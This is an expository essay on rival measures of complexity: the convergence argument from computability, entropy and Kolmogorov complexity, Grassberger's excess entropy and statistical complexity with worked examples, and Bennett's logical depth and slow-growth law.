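# Rival measures of complexity and integrated information, and what their disagreement shows

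## What agreement between independent definitions can show

A complexity measure is a formula or procedure that assigns a number to an object, such as a string of symbols, a weather record or a brain, and is intended to give higher numbers to more complex objects. Physicists and computer scientists began proposing many such measures in the 1980s, and *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) cites an admittedly incomplete list of more than forty. Two neighbouring fields also have competing measures. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that dates from 2004, rests on a quantity called phi, which its proponents have redefined several times. Researchers who study agents have proposed several ways to measure how strongly a system optimizes or pursues a goal. In all three fields, the measures often rank the same systems differently. How worrying this disagreement is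 depends on what agreement would have shown.

### The convergence argument

A formalization is a mathematical definition that someone offers as a precise version of an informal concept. It is hard to check because the concept it has to match is not itself mathematical. Chu (2008), in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, separates the recipe for measuring a quantity from the quantity's meaning. For entropy in thermodynamics, the recipe is S = Q/T, heat divided by temperature, and the meaning comes from the laws of thermodynamics and the link to disorder. Recipes are easy to invent. Anyone who can measure Q and T can also calculate Q²√T, though the result is almost certainly useless. Chu adds that if a notion has several recipes, they must all give the same results.

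Convergence here means that independently devised formalizations turn out to be equivalent in some stated sense. Divergence means that formalizations of the same informal concept give values or rankings that no rescaling can reconcile. Philosophers of mathematics often call convergence "confluence". Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, reduces arguments from confluence to a template in which the fact that all these equivalences hold is evidence for some conclusion. The conclusion may be that the definition is correct, or only that it is mathematically robust or fruitful to study.

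The model case is computability. In the early 1930s logicians wanted an exact definition of an effective method, a finite list of instructions that a person can carry out with pencil and paper and no ingenuity. Alonzo Church proposed lambda-definability, which obtains the values of a function by repeated substitution of symbols. Kurt Gödel described the general recursive functions in lectures in 1934. Alan Turing, working independently, described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. These definitions seem to have little in common, yet Church and Stephen Kleene proved that the first two pick out the same class of functions, and Turing showed in his paper of 1936–37 that his machines compute that class too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), every later attempt at an exact characterization has picked out the same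 class. In a letter that Chen quotes, Church recalled telling Gödel that he would undertake to prove that any half-satisfactory definition was included in lambda-definability. Gödel later said that Turing's concept gave an "absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", one that does not depend on the choice of formalism. He contrasted it with provability, which logicians had only managed to define relative to a given language.

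### A Bayesian example

People disagree about how much evidence this convergence provides. Arbital's *Church-Turing thesis*, an online explainer, calls the equivalence of Church's and Turing's models "massive evidence" for both. The computer scientists Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich call the argument from convergence weak.

Suppose the prior probability that a word refers to one natural concept is 0.5. Suppose also that two serious attempts to define it agree with probability 0.6 if the concept exists, and with probability 0.05, by luck, if it does not. By Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 1 by 0.6/0.05 = 12, which raises the probability to about 0.92. Disagreement multiplies the prior odds by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers the probability to about 0.30. Three independent disagreements multiply the prior odds by about 0.075, which lowers the probability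 to about 0.07.

With these numbers, one agreement is much stronger evidence for a real concept than one disagreement is against it, because we assumed that attempts at a real concept miss 40 percent of the time. The history of computability suggests that this assumption is plausible. Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions in 1923, and for a few years one could hope that they were all the calculable functions. Then in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function that is not primitive recursive. If competent attempts at a real concept instead agree 95 percent of the time, a single disagreement would cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.05.

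The argument from agreement is weakest where it assumes that the definitions are independent. The logician Georg Kreisel asked of the equivalence argument, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Elliott Mendelson granted that all the equivalent notions might define something close to effective computability but not identical with it. In the calculation, a shared assumption makes agreement more likely even if there is no natural concept. If the chance of such agreement is 0.4 instead of 0.05, agreement multiplies the odds of a natural concept by only 1.5, and the probability reaches only 0.60. A shared assumption also limits what the agreement is about. The definitions of the 1930s were all analyses of what a human being can calculate by rote. Allen Newell later took their equivalence as a result about every possible machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues is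 a fallacy. The equivalence did not persuade Gödel, who thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and, by Kleene's account, seems to have accepted it only after Turing had analysed step by step what a person does when calculating.

Arguments from disagreement have the same weakness. If definition A disagrees with B, C and D, one bad choice in A may explain all three disagreements, and the probability that a natural concept exists should stay closer to 0.30 than to 0.07. All four definitions may also share a poor premise, such as that every object comes as a string of symbols, and that premise may cause the disagreements. Disagreement is even weaker evidence when the definitions have different purposes. Designers of algorithms use "complexity" for the time or memory that a computation needs, and nobody counts it as a failure that this differs from the complexity of a physical pattern.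 If different purposes cut the chance of agreement from 0.6 to 0.2 even where a natural concept exists, one disagreement only lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.46.

### Entropy and its relatives

Church and Turing each defined a class of functions, and two classes are either the same or different. Complexity measures produce numbers instead, and most of them use five quantities from information theory.

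Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, introduced his entropy in the 1940s. For a random variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. In *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, the corrected text of a 1989 survey, Grassberger (2012) explains entropy as roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a good questioner needs to find out the value. Identifying one of four equally likely cards takes two questions, and the entropy is 2 bits.

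The entropy rate, h, extends this to an endless sequence. It is the average uncertainty, in bits per symbol, about the next symbol for someone who knows the whole past. In a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, with a coin toss deciding which comes first, a single symbol on its own has an entropy of 1 bit. But anyone who has seen one symbol can predict all the rest, so h = 0. In a "sticky" sequence, where each symbol repeats the last one with probability 0.9, h is 0.47.

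Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = H(Y) + H(Z) − H(Y,Z).

Here H(Y|Z) is the average entropy left in Y once Z is known, and H(Y,Z) is the entropy of the pair. The mutual information between neighbours in the sticky sequence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, compared with zero between two separate coin tosses.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

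D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

Grassberger interprets the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the number of extra bits per symbol needed when a code is designed for Q but the data follow P. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the code is designed for a fair coin, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the coin is fair and the code is designed for 90 percent heads, it is 0.74 bits. Because swapping P and Q can change the divergence, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is a special case: the divergence of the true joint distribution of two variables from the one that would hold if they were independent.

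Kolmogorov complexity, K, is defined without probabilities. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, so it is itself a small case of convergence. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer, print the string x and halt. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) sets out a version in which no valid program may be the beginning of another. A very short program can print 10,000 alternating zeros and ones, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits.

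The computer has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, as Grassberger points out, for any string one could build a machine that prints it on the input "0", and every string would have complexity 1. No general procedure can calculate K, because no procedure can determine in every case whether a program will ever stop.

The table gives the values for four simple sequences. The last column leaves out constants and slowly growing terms.

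| Sequence | Entropy of one symbol | Entropy rate | Mutual information of neighbours | K of the first n symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000… | 0 | 0 | 0 | log₂ n |
| 0101…, random start | 1 | 0 | 1 | log₂ n |
| Sticky, 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47n |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | n |

For nearly every sequence that a stationary random source emits (one whose statistics do not drift), K per symbol tends to the entropy rate h as the sequence grows, so their match in the examples is not a coincidence. One definition starts from probabilities and the other from programs, so their agreement is real evidence that they capture something. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008) state without hedging, in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, that both measure degrees of randomness. The digits of π are one exception to the agreement, because they pass for random by every statistical criterion,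 yet a short program prints them. Grassberger attributes the mismatch to a difference in task. K is the information needed to specify the first n digits, while h is the much larger average information needed to specify any n consecutive digits.

### Grades of agreement

How closely two measures agree matters as much as whether they agree. The strictest form of agreement is equality of values. For example, one can define the entropy rate as the limit of the entropy of n symbols divided by n, or as the limit of the uncertainty about symbol n given all the symbols before it. For stationary processes, the two limits are equal.

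The next kind of agreement is equality up to a constant or a logarithm. A string's Kolmogorov complexity on one universal computer differs from its complexity on another by at most the length of the program that makes one imitate the other, whatever the string. Specifying where to stop printing adds roughly log₂ n bits for a string of n symbols, or about 20 bits for a million symbols. Such differences are negligible for long strings, but for a string of fifty symbols they can outweigh the differences being measured, and two computers may well rank the same pair of short strings in opposite orders.

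Two measures can also give different values but the same ranking. Wiesner and Ladyman compare the entropy of a biased coin with its variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of heads. At p = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the variance is 0.09, 0.19 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.47, 0.81 and 1. One curve is a rescaled version of the other, so either measure can show which coin is less predictable. But this agreement doesn't extend to all random variables. A variable that is 0 or 100 with equal probability has a variance of 2,500 and an entropy of 1 bit, while one that takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability has a variance of 1.25 and an entropy of 2 bits.

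Two definitions agree more loosely when they match only on extreme cases. Shannon's entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. So is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which is −log₂ Σ p(x)². Now take 26 possible outcomes and two distributions over them. In the first, two outcomes have probability 0.5 each. In the second, one outcome has probability 0.75 and the other 25 have 0.01 each. The second distribution is more uncertain by Shannon's formula (1.97 bits against 1) but less uncertain by Rényi's (0.82 bits against 1). On Grassberger's account, a further requirement singles out Shannon's formula, that information can arrive in pieces without loss: H(Y,Z) = H(Z) + H(Y|Z). The Rényi entropies break this rule when Y and Z are correlated.

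Two measures agree least when they rank the same systems in opposite orders. The entropy rate is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for an alternating sequence, and mutual information between neighbours reverses these values. No order-preserving rescaling can turn one ranking into the other, and if two people offered these as measures of "complexity", at least one of them would have to mean something else by the word.

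Looser grades of agreement are also easier to reach by luck or by design, so the 0.05 in the Bayesian example has to be higher for them.

### The search for a measure of structure

The entropy rate of a binary sequence is at most 1 bit per symbol, and only independent, evenly balanced symbols reach that limit. Because there are few short programs, typical coin-toss strings also come within a few bits of the highest possible K. By either measure, then, a binary source's most complex output is a run of coin tosses, which is not what most people mean by complex. In his web notebook *Complexity Measures* (1999, still updated), Shalizi complains that K is "really telling us what's random, not what's complicated".

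Grassberger makes the point with three pictures, one regular, one irregular but patterned, and one random. Virtually nobody calls the regular one complex. Some people hesitate between the other two, but they usually rule out the random one as the more complex once they hear that it came from a random number generator. He explains that they stop looking at the particular dots and think of the whole class of such pictures, which is trivial to describe because it has no features. Similarly, K for a drop of liquid would be the length of a description of where every atom is, but nobody wants that description. *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* (López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet, 1995) gives an example from the ordered extreme, a perfect crystal, which the distances and symmetries of one elementary cell are enough to describe.

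Researchers therefore wanted a measure of structure to use alongside the measure of randomness. That search continues in 2026 with *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which aims to separate the structural part of information from whatever an observer with limited computing power cannot predict. The usual starting point has been the requirement that a complexity measure be small for both perfectly ordered and perfectly random objects. This can be called the one-hump criterion, because a graph of complexity against randomness then starts low, rises somewhere in the middle and comes down again.

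Feldman and colleagues report that researchers commonly go further and require the measure to be zero at both ends, and that several authors have made this their only constraint. Feldman and Crutchfield had already objected in *Measures of Statistical Complexity* (1998) that many different functions meet this requirement. Two measures that meet it agree on crystals and coin tosses because their authors built them to. This agreement would be just as likely if no natural concept of complexity existed.

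## 1986–1989: Measures of the memory needed for prediction

The one-hump criterion specifies only how a complexity measure should treat crystals and coin tosses. Peter Grassberger, a physicist at the University of Wuppertal, started instead from the task of forecasting the next symbol of a sequence. He asked how much of the past a forecaster has to remember to do this as well as possible. Forecasting a constant sequence requires no memory, because the next symbol is always the same. Forecasting coin tosses requires none either, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one. A measure of this memory is therefore zero at both extremes without anyone having to build that in.

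Grassberger (1986), in *Toward a Quantitative Theory of Self-Generated Complexity*, defined two quantities. His "true measure complexity" is the smallest average amount of information about the past that a forecaster must store to give the right probabilities for what comes next. His "effective measure complexity" is the amount that would be enough if the forecaster could use the stored information with 100 percent efficiency. The effective measure complexity is now usually called the excess entropy, E. The true measure complexity is now called the statistical complexity, C_mu, a name the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young gave it in 1989.

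### Excess entropy

Let H(L) be the entropy of a block of L consecutive symbols, and let h(L) = H(L) − H(L − 1). This is the uncertainty about a symbol for someone who has seen only the L − 1 symbols before it. As L grows, h(L) falls towards the entropy rate h, since extra context cannot make the best forecast worse. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, write the excess entropy as the sum of all the overestimates along the way:

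E = Σ [h(L) − h], for L = 1, 2, 3, …

In the alternating sequence 0101…, h(1) is 1 bit and every later h(L) is 0, so E = 1 bit. From that bit, the observer knows where in the cycle the sequence is. For any sequence that repeats with period p, E = log₂ p.

Grassberger's derivation shows why the formula relates to memory. Suppose that seeing N symbols back instead of N − 1 cuts the uncertainty about the next symbol by δ(N) bits. A forecaster must then have kept at least δ(N) bits about the Nth symbol back for N steps. Because a new symbol arrives at every step, the forecaster holds N such contributions at any moment. The total over all distances is Σ N·δ(N), which is the sum for E with its terms rearranged.

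E is now usually defined more briefly, as the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. This gives the same number. A past and a future of L symbols each have mutual information H(L) + H(L) − H(2L). If E is finite, H(L) approaches E + hL for long blocks, so the mutual information approaches 2(E + hL) − (E + 2hL) = E. Crutchfield and Feldman call E the "cost of amnesia" because the sequence looks more random, by a total of E bits, to a forecaster who suddenly loses track of it.

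These definitions give equal values. The quantity they define has an unusual number of names. Crutchfield and Feldman list "stored information", "predictive information", "reduced Rényi entropy of order 1" and "complexity", along with Grassberger's term. In a footnote to his lecture, Grassberger credits Robert Shaw with introducing the quantity in 1984, under the name excess entropy, and rejects claims that Crutchfield and Norman Packard introduced it in 1983.

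This convergence is weaker evidence than the convergence on computability in the 1930s, because all these versions start from Shannon's entropy. A version based on programs would be a better test. Gregory Chaitin proposed one in 1979, using Kolmogorov complexity in place of Shannon's entropy to measure what the parts of a structure have in common. In 1986 Grassberger could only conjecture that Chaitin's version would match the Shannon version for strictly stationary sources.

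### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

C_mu measures how much a forecaster has to store, so calculating it starts with working out which differences between pasts matter for prediction. Computational mechanics, the approach to structure that Crutchfield and his colleagues developed, does this in four steps.

1. For every possible past, write down the probability of every possible future.
2. Put two pasts in the same group if, and only if, these probabilities are identical. Each group is a causal state.
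3. For each causal state, record the probability of each next symbol and the state that follows it. The symbol always settles which state that is, because two pasts with the same forecast still have the same forecast after the same symbol is added to both. The states and the arrows between them make up the epsilon-machine.
4. Find the fraction of time p(s) that the machine spends in each state s, and take the entropy: C_mu = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

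*Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, by Crutchfield and Shalizi, gives an example that shows why the grouping is necessary. A machine has three states arranged in a ring. At each step it either stays where it is and prints 0 or moves to the next state and prints 1, with equal probability. It spends a third of its time in each state, so the states have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and adding more states to the ring would raise this without limit. But the output is equivalent to a series of fair coin tosses, so every past gives the same forecast. There is therefore only one causal state, and C_mu = 0.

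No other summary of the past can forecast as well with less memory. A summary that merged two causal states would give the same forecast for both, although their correct forecasts differ. An equally good summary can therefore differ only by splitting causal states into smaller groups, which never lowers the entropy.

Using the entropy of the states instead of their number also changes the results. Stephen Wolfram had studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update by one simple rule. He measured the complexity of their patterns as the logarithm of the number of states in the smallest machine that can check whether a pattern is possible. Grassberger compared this with the entropy of the states of such machines. For four rules whose patterns seem to die out to all zeros, Wolfram's measure rose between the second and third time steps while the entropy fell. The machines grew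 mostly by adding states that they rarely visited.

### Why E cannot exceed C_mu

Everything that the past says about the future is contained in the present causal state, because pasts in the same state have the same forecast. The mutual information between past and future is therefore equal to the mutual information between causal state and future:

E = H(state) − H(state | future) = C_mu − H(state | future).

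The last term is an entropy and cannot be negative, so E ≤ C_mu. This term equals the gap between E and C_mu, and it measures the uncertainty about the present state that would remain for someone who could see the entire future but none of the past. In 1986 Grassberger attributed the gap to coding, because using the information efficiently means encoding it, and the encoding itself takes up storage. He later remarked in his lecture that the inequality seemed very weak in most of the cases studied, meaning that E was usually far below C_mu.

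### The golden mean process

In the golden mean process, no two 0s are adjacent. (The number of allowed sequences of each length is a Fibonacci number, hence the name.) After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0, it is always 1.

Only the last symbol matters for the forecast, so there are two causal states. State A contains all pasts that end in 1, and state B contains all pasts that end in 0. From A, the machine moves to B half of the time, and from B it always returns to A at the next step. It therefore spends half as much time in B as in A, which is 1/3 of its time in B and 2/3 in A.

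In A the next symbol is worth 1 bit, and in B it is worth nothing, so

h = (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·0 = 2/3 bit.

The entropy of the states is

C_mu = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits.

To get E, imagine someone who sees the future and wants to know the present state. With probability 1/3 the next symbol is 0, and the state must be A, because B never prints a 0. With probability 2/3 the next symbol is 1. This happens equally often from A (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) and from B (1/3 × 1 = 1/3), so the observer is left with a full bit of uncertainty. Later symbols cannot help, since the machine is in A after the 1 wherever it started. The average uncertainty that remains is 2/3 of a bit, and

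E = 0.9183 − 0.6667 = 0.252 bits.

Grassberger had analyzed this process in 1986 for any probability of printing a 0 from A, and found that E was always less than the true measure complexity.

### The even process

In the even process, 1s come only in blocks of even length, so 0110 and 011110 can occur but 010 and 01110 cannot. From state A, the machine either prints 0 and stays or prints 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it must print the second 1 of the pair and return to A. A forecaster can find the state by counting the 1s since the last 0, because the state is A when the count is even and B when it is odd.

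This is the golden mean machine with the labels swapped on the two arrows out of A. The arrows have the same probabilities, so the machine again spends 2/3 of its time in A, with h = 2/3 bit and C_mu = 0.918 bits. The frequency of 0s is also the same, one in three.

But an observer can now work out the current state from future outputs by counting the 1s before the next 0. The machine is in A if the count is even, including zero, and in B, halfway through a pair, if it is odd. A 0 is certain to appear eventually, so no uncertainty about the state remains and E = C_mu = 0.918 bits.

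The sum of overestimates gives the same result by a different calculation:

| Symbols already seen | Uncertainty about the next: golden mean | Uncertainty about the next: even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.874 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.770 |
| All | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The golden mean process has only one overestimate, 0.918 − 0.667, which is 0.252 bits before rounding. The even process has infinitely many, because an observer who has seen only 1s cannot tell whether the first 1 began a pair or ended one. The chance of having seen only 1s halves with every two further symbols, and so does the overestimate. The first two overestimates add up to 0.459 bits, the next two to half of that, and so on, for a total of 0.918 bits.

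Feldman and Crutchfield give an upper bound of 1 − h on E for binary sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. For both processes, this bound is 0.333 bits. E is below the bound for the golden mean process and far above it for the even process.

In 1986 Grassberger also gave an example in which the two measures are equal, a sequence in which both 0s and 1s come only in pairs. The machine is between pairs half of the time, in the middle of a pair of 0s a quarter of the time, and in the middle of a pair of 1s a quarter of the time, so its states have an entropy of 1.5 bits. E is also 1.5 bits because, as in the even process, the length of the first run in the future shows whether a pair is already under way.

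### What each quantity is for

E and C_mu can also rank two processes in opposite orders, so rescaling one measure cannot always make it agree with the other. The "sticky" sequence, which has a 0.9 chance of repeating the last symbol, has two causal states, one for each value of that symbol. It spends half of its time in each, so C_mu is 1 bit, while E is 0.53 bits. Both measures are 0.918 bits for the even process, so the sticky sequence is more complex than the even process by C_mu but less complex by E.

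Neither measure has to be wrong, because they serve different purposes. Someone building a forecasting device needs to know C_mu, the memory the device will use on average, while E measures how much there is to gain from keeping records. Shalizi (2010), in *Quantitative Complexity Measures*, asks what a complexity number is good for, and both of these have a clear use. They conflict only when someone offers both as *the* complexity of a process. Grassberger did not expect a single measure to exist. In his lecture he matched each of about ten measures to a task, such as storing, checking or forecasting a sequence, and argued that a complex object has no single most important task.

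C_mu can jump, which is awkward for a measure of structure. If the sticky sequence repeats with probability 0.51, it is almost indistinguishable from coin tosses, and E is only 0.0003 bits. But the two pasts still lead to slightly different forecasts, so C_mu is a full bit. At exactly 0.5 the states merge and C_mu drops to zero. The forecaster's memory can also be infinite in cases that look simple. In many chaotic sequences the probabilities depend on a real number, and each further digit of that number improves a long forecast a little. Grassberger suggested allowing small errors in the forecast, but admitted that there are many ways to do this and that any of them is "somewhat unaesthetic". Based on his simulations, E seems to stay finite for such sequences.

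An observer can also estimate E from block frequencies without knowing what mechanism produced them, and for this reason Grassberger thought it the most relevant of his measures for physics. But estimates from short blocks can be far too low. If an observer of the even process has reliable statistics for blocks of up to four symbols and takes the last estimate of the entropy rate, 0.770, as the true value, the calculated E is 0.27 bits instead of 0.918. The even process then looks much like the golden mean process. Grassberger warned that an observer who misses long-range regularities always overestimates h and so underestimates E, which makes the estimate a lower limit.

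Grassberger (1986), *How to measure self-generated complexity*, reports that some patterns have zero randomness and infinite complexity. One comes from repeatedly replacing a number x with a − x² and recording whether each result is negative or positive. At a = 2, for almost every starting value, the record is as unpredictable as coin tosses, so forecasting is easy because one can only guess. At the value of a called the Feigenbaum point, where the rule has gone through an endless series of period doublings, h is zero and the past determines the next symbol. But every time the length of a block doubles, its entropy rises by another bit. The forecaster sometimes has to look back extremely far, and both E and C_mu are infinite. That result follows from the mathematics. Grassberger also inferred zero randomness and infinite E for a cellular automaton known as rule 22, but by extending a slowly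 falling curve well beyond the blocks he had measured.

Neither quantity satisfies the one-hump criterion if "perfectly ordered" means h = 0. Feldman and Crutchfield answer that a zero entropy rate shows perfect predictability, not perfect order. Sequences of period 1 and period 1729 both have h = 0, but tracking the position in the longer cycle takes log₂ 1729, or 10.8 bits, of memory. On this view, a measure that is zero for both fails to capture this difference in memory.

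### The problem of two dimensions

Unlike a sequence, a picture has no past or future. Scanning can turn it into a sequence, but the result then depends on how it is scanned.

Suppose a sheet has 100 very long rows, each an independent sticky sequence. Someone who reads along the rows needs to remember only the last symbol, so C_mu is 1 bit and E is 0.53 bits, apart from small effects where rows end. Someone who reads down the columns meets consecutive symbols of a row 100 symbols apart and has to remember the last symbol of every row, so C_mu is 100 bits and E is 53 bits. Both measures are 100 times larger for the same sheet, while the entropy rate is 0.47 bits per symbol either way.

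Grassberger himself raised this problem in 1986. He considered scanning a picture along a spiral but rejected the idea because the turns of the spiral keep getting longer. Neighbouring points end up arbitrarily far apart in the sequence, so any picture with correlation between neighbours would have infinite complexity.

Grassberger then considered a definition without a path. The points around a randomly chosen point are revealed one at a time, and each drop in uncertainty about the chosen point is multiplied by the distance to the point that caused it. The smallest sum over all orders of revealing the points is a kind of effective measure complexity, but he could find no natural counterpart for the true measure complexity. Oddly, under this definition the full history of a cellular automaton, drawn as a picture with time running down the page, can be less complex than a single row of it.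 He was unsure whether to count this as a fault, because he thought complexity might generally arise from hiding the information that would make prediction easy.

His other proposal was to try all possible scanning paths, including those that visit a point more than once, and take the smallest value. On the sheet of sticky rows, this rules out reading down the columns. The method works for both quantities, and he recommended it as a solution in his 1989 lecture. He acknowledged, however, that finding the best path can be a formidable task and that no general algorithm exists for it.

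## 1988: Measures of how hard an object is to produce

Excess entropy and statistical complexity describe a source that keeps emitting symbols. Two proposals from 1988 instead measure a single finished object, such as a fossil or a book, by what it took to produce it. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, counted the steps of computation in the object's most plausible history. The physicists Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels measured the uncertainty about which history led to the object's present state. Both proposals began from the intuition that a complex object is one with a long or difficult past, but they can rank the same two objects in opposite orders.

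### The bacterium in the flask

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett uses a flask of sterile nutrient solution to rule out free energy, the energy available to do work, as a measure of complexity. A single bacterium can turn the solution into a thriving culture, which is more complex but has less free energy. Complexity also doesn't add up the way energy does. One bacterium seems much more complex than none, but only slightly less complex than a flask full of its descendants.

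Without the first bacterium, the solution almost never turns into a culture, although the second law of thermodynamics permits the change. Bennett suggested that complexity obeys its own law, the slow-growth law, under which it can increase slowly, as it did over geological time, but cannot increase quickly except by a very unlikely accident.

The law also counts against a close relative of excess entropy, the mutual information between distant parts of an object. A hammer blow to a piece of glass instantly creates a large amount of mutual information, because the fracture surfaces match atom by atom. Bennett did see the measure's appeal, since it is much higher for an animal than for a crystal. He estimated that two cells from opposite ends of an animal share a hundred megabits or more because they have the same genome, while distant parts of a crystal share only a few bits.

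### Logical depth

Bennett proposed his alternative as a definition of organization in *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization* and worked out the details in 1988. He treats the shortest program that produces a string as its most plausible explanation, and that program's running time as the number of steps in the string's most plausible history.

The running time of the shortest program is an unreliable measure of depth, because a program one bit longer might run a million times faster. The definition therefore has a second parameter, significance. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett calls a string d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. A program is compressible by s bits if another program, s bits shorter, can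 print it. Bennett regards the extra bits as ad hoc assumptions, so any explanation of a deep string as the result of a quick process requires at least s bits of such assumptions.

A closely related version uses the probability that a universal computer, given coin tosses as its program, prints x and stops. The string x is d-deep with s bits of significance if less than 1/2ˢ of that probability comes from runs that finish within d steps. For s = 20, this share is less than one in a million. Bennett compares this to a statistical test that rejects the hypothesis that x originated quickly.

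Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use a simpler variant, the running time of the fastest program that is at most c bits longer than the shortest. Suppose a string of a million bits has three programs worth considering. The shortest has 1,000 bits and runs for 10¹² steps. Another has 1,010 bits and runs for 10⁹ steps. The third contains the whole string and prints it, so it has about a million bits and runs for about a million steps. The depth is 10¹² for c below 10, 10⁹ for c from 10 to about 999,000, and about 10⁶ above that. The 10⁹ figure is the most informative because it holds for almost any reasonable choice of c.

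A string of a million zeros is shallow because a loop that prints 0 a million times is fast and close to the shortest program for it. A typical string of a million coin tosses is also shallow. No program for it is much shorter than the string itself, so a program that contains the string and prints it is fast and close to the shortest. Logical depth is therefore low for both highly ordered and random strings, although it is not defined in terms of order or randomness.

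### Examples of deep strings

Bennett's first candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of π. They look random, but a short program can produce them by calculating π and discarding the first million digits. That program is slow, and Bennett knew of no short program that prints them quickly. He said only that the string might be deep, because nobody had proved that a short, fast program does not exist.

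Bennett constructed a string, x, whose depth he could prove. A computer fed with coin tosses has some probability of printing each N-bit string within 2ᴺ steps. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(N/2) strings can have a probability of 2^(−N/2) or more. Since there are 2ᴺ strings, some must have a lower probability, and x is the first of these in alphabetical order.

This recipe is a program for x. It needs about log₂ N bits to specify N and a fixed number of bits, c, for everything else. The probability of x is therefore at least about 2^−(log₂ N + c) with no time limit, but less than 2^(−N/2) within 2ᴺ steps. Dividing the second probability by the first shows that x is 2ᴺ-deep with about N/2 − log₂ N − c bits of significance. If N is 10,000 and c is 1,000, the significance is almost 4,000 bits. The construction proves that deep strings exist, but Bennett conceded that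 no physical system could carry it out because it needs far too much time and memory.

Antunes and colleagues give an example that separates structure from Kolmogorov complexity. It is a string with one bit for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, recording whether that program eventually stops. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is close to n, about the same as that of a string of n coin tosses. Anyone who knows how many of the programs stop can reconstruct the string by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped, since the others never will. But this takes as long as the slowest program that stops.

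Bennett counts such records as deep and contrasts them with Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. The digits of omega encode the same information in exponentially fewer bits, but they are random and therefore shallow. Recovering the record from them takes an enormous computation, and the digits contain no evidence that anyone has carried it out. The shortest program for any deep string is also shallow because, like omega's digits, it is incompressible, so printing it directly is close to the best way to produce it.

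### The slow-growth law

The slow-growth law can be proved from the definition by compressibility. Suppose a process, described by a program q, turns a string y into x in r steps, and x is d-deep with s bits of significance. If a program p computes y in fewer than d − r steps, then running p and then q computes x in fewer than d steps, so the combined program must be compressible by at least s bits. At most |q| of those bits can come from q, where |q| is the length of q. The rest must come from p, so p is compressible by about s − |q| bits. This is true of every such p, so y was already (d − r)-deep, with about s − |q| bits of significance.

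A short, fast process therefore cannot make a deep string from a shallow one. The process has to be short because a long q could contain x. Running that q would amount to bringing in a deep object from outside, as with the bacterium in the flask.

Processes that involve chance can break the rule, but rarely. Under the probability version of the definition, the probability of quickly producing a particular deep string from coin tosses is less than 2⁻ˢ times the probability of producing it with no time limit. The probabilities with no time limit add up to at most 1 over all strings, so the total probability of quickly producing a string of that depth and significance is below 2⁻ˢ.

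The sketch leaves out the overhead of joining programs and of moving from one computer to another. Bennett's full result holds only up to a polynomial in the running time, since one universal computer may need t² steps for a task that another completes in t. The significance also shifts by a constant and a logarithmic term. He estimated that strings must be longer than a few thousand bits for depth to be reasonably robust.

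Combining two shallow objects can quickly produce depth if the relationship between them is deep. For example, let x be a deep string, r an equally long string of coin tosses, and y a string with a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 wherever they agree. On its own, y is as random as r, so both are almost certainly shallow. But the pair is deep, because comparing r with y quickly gives x.

Copying a deep string, or padding it with zeros or random digits, barely changes its depth, which matches the intuition about the bacteria. Bennett also accepted odder consequences. He told an audience that a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside their hotel probably made the ground around it nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer, because the tab was so implausible without biological evolution. Depth can also decrease. Dead bacteria are deep at first but become shallow once they have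 decayed to an equilibrium mixture of carbon dioxide, water and other substances.

### The choice of computer

After the talk, Lloyd asked whether the pull-tab was as complex as the civilization that produced it. Bennett answered that this depended partly on whether one measures depth on a serial computer, which performs one operation at a time, or on a parallel computer, which can simulate many processes at once.

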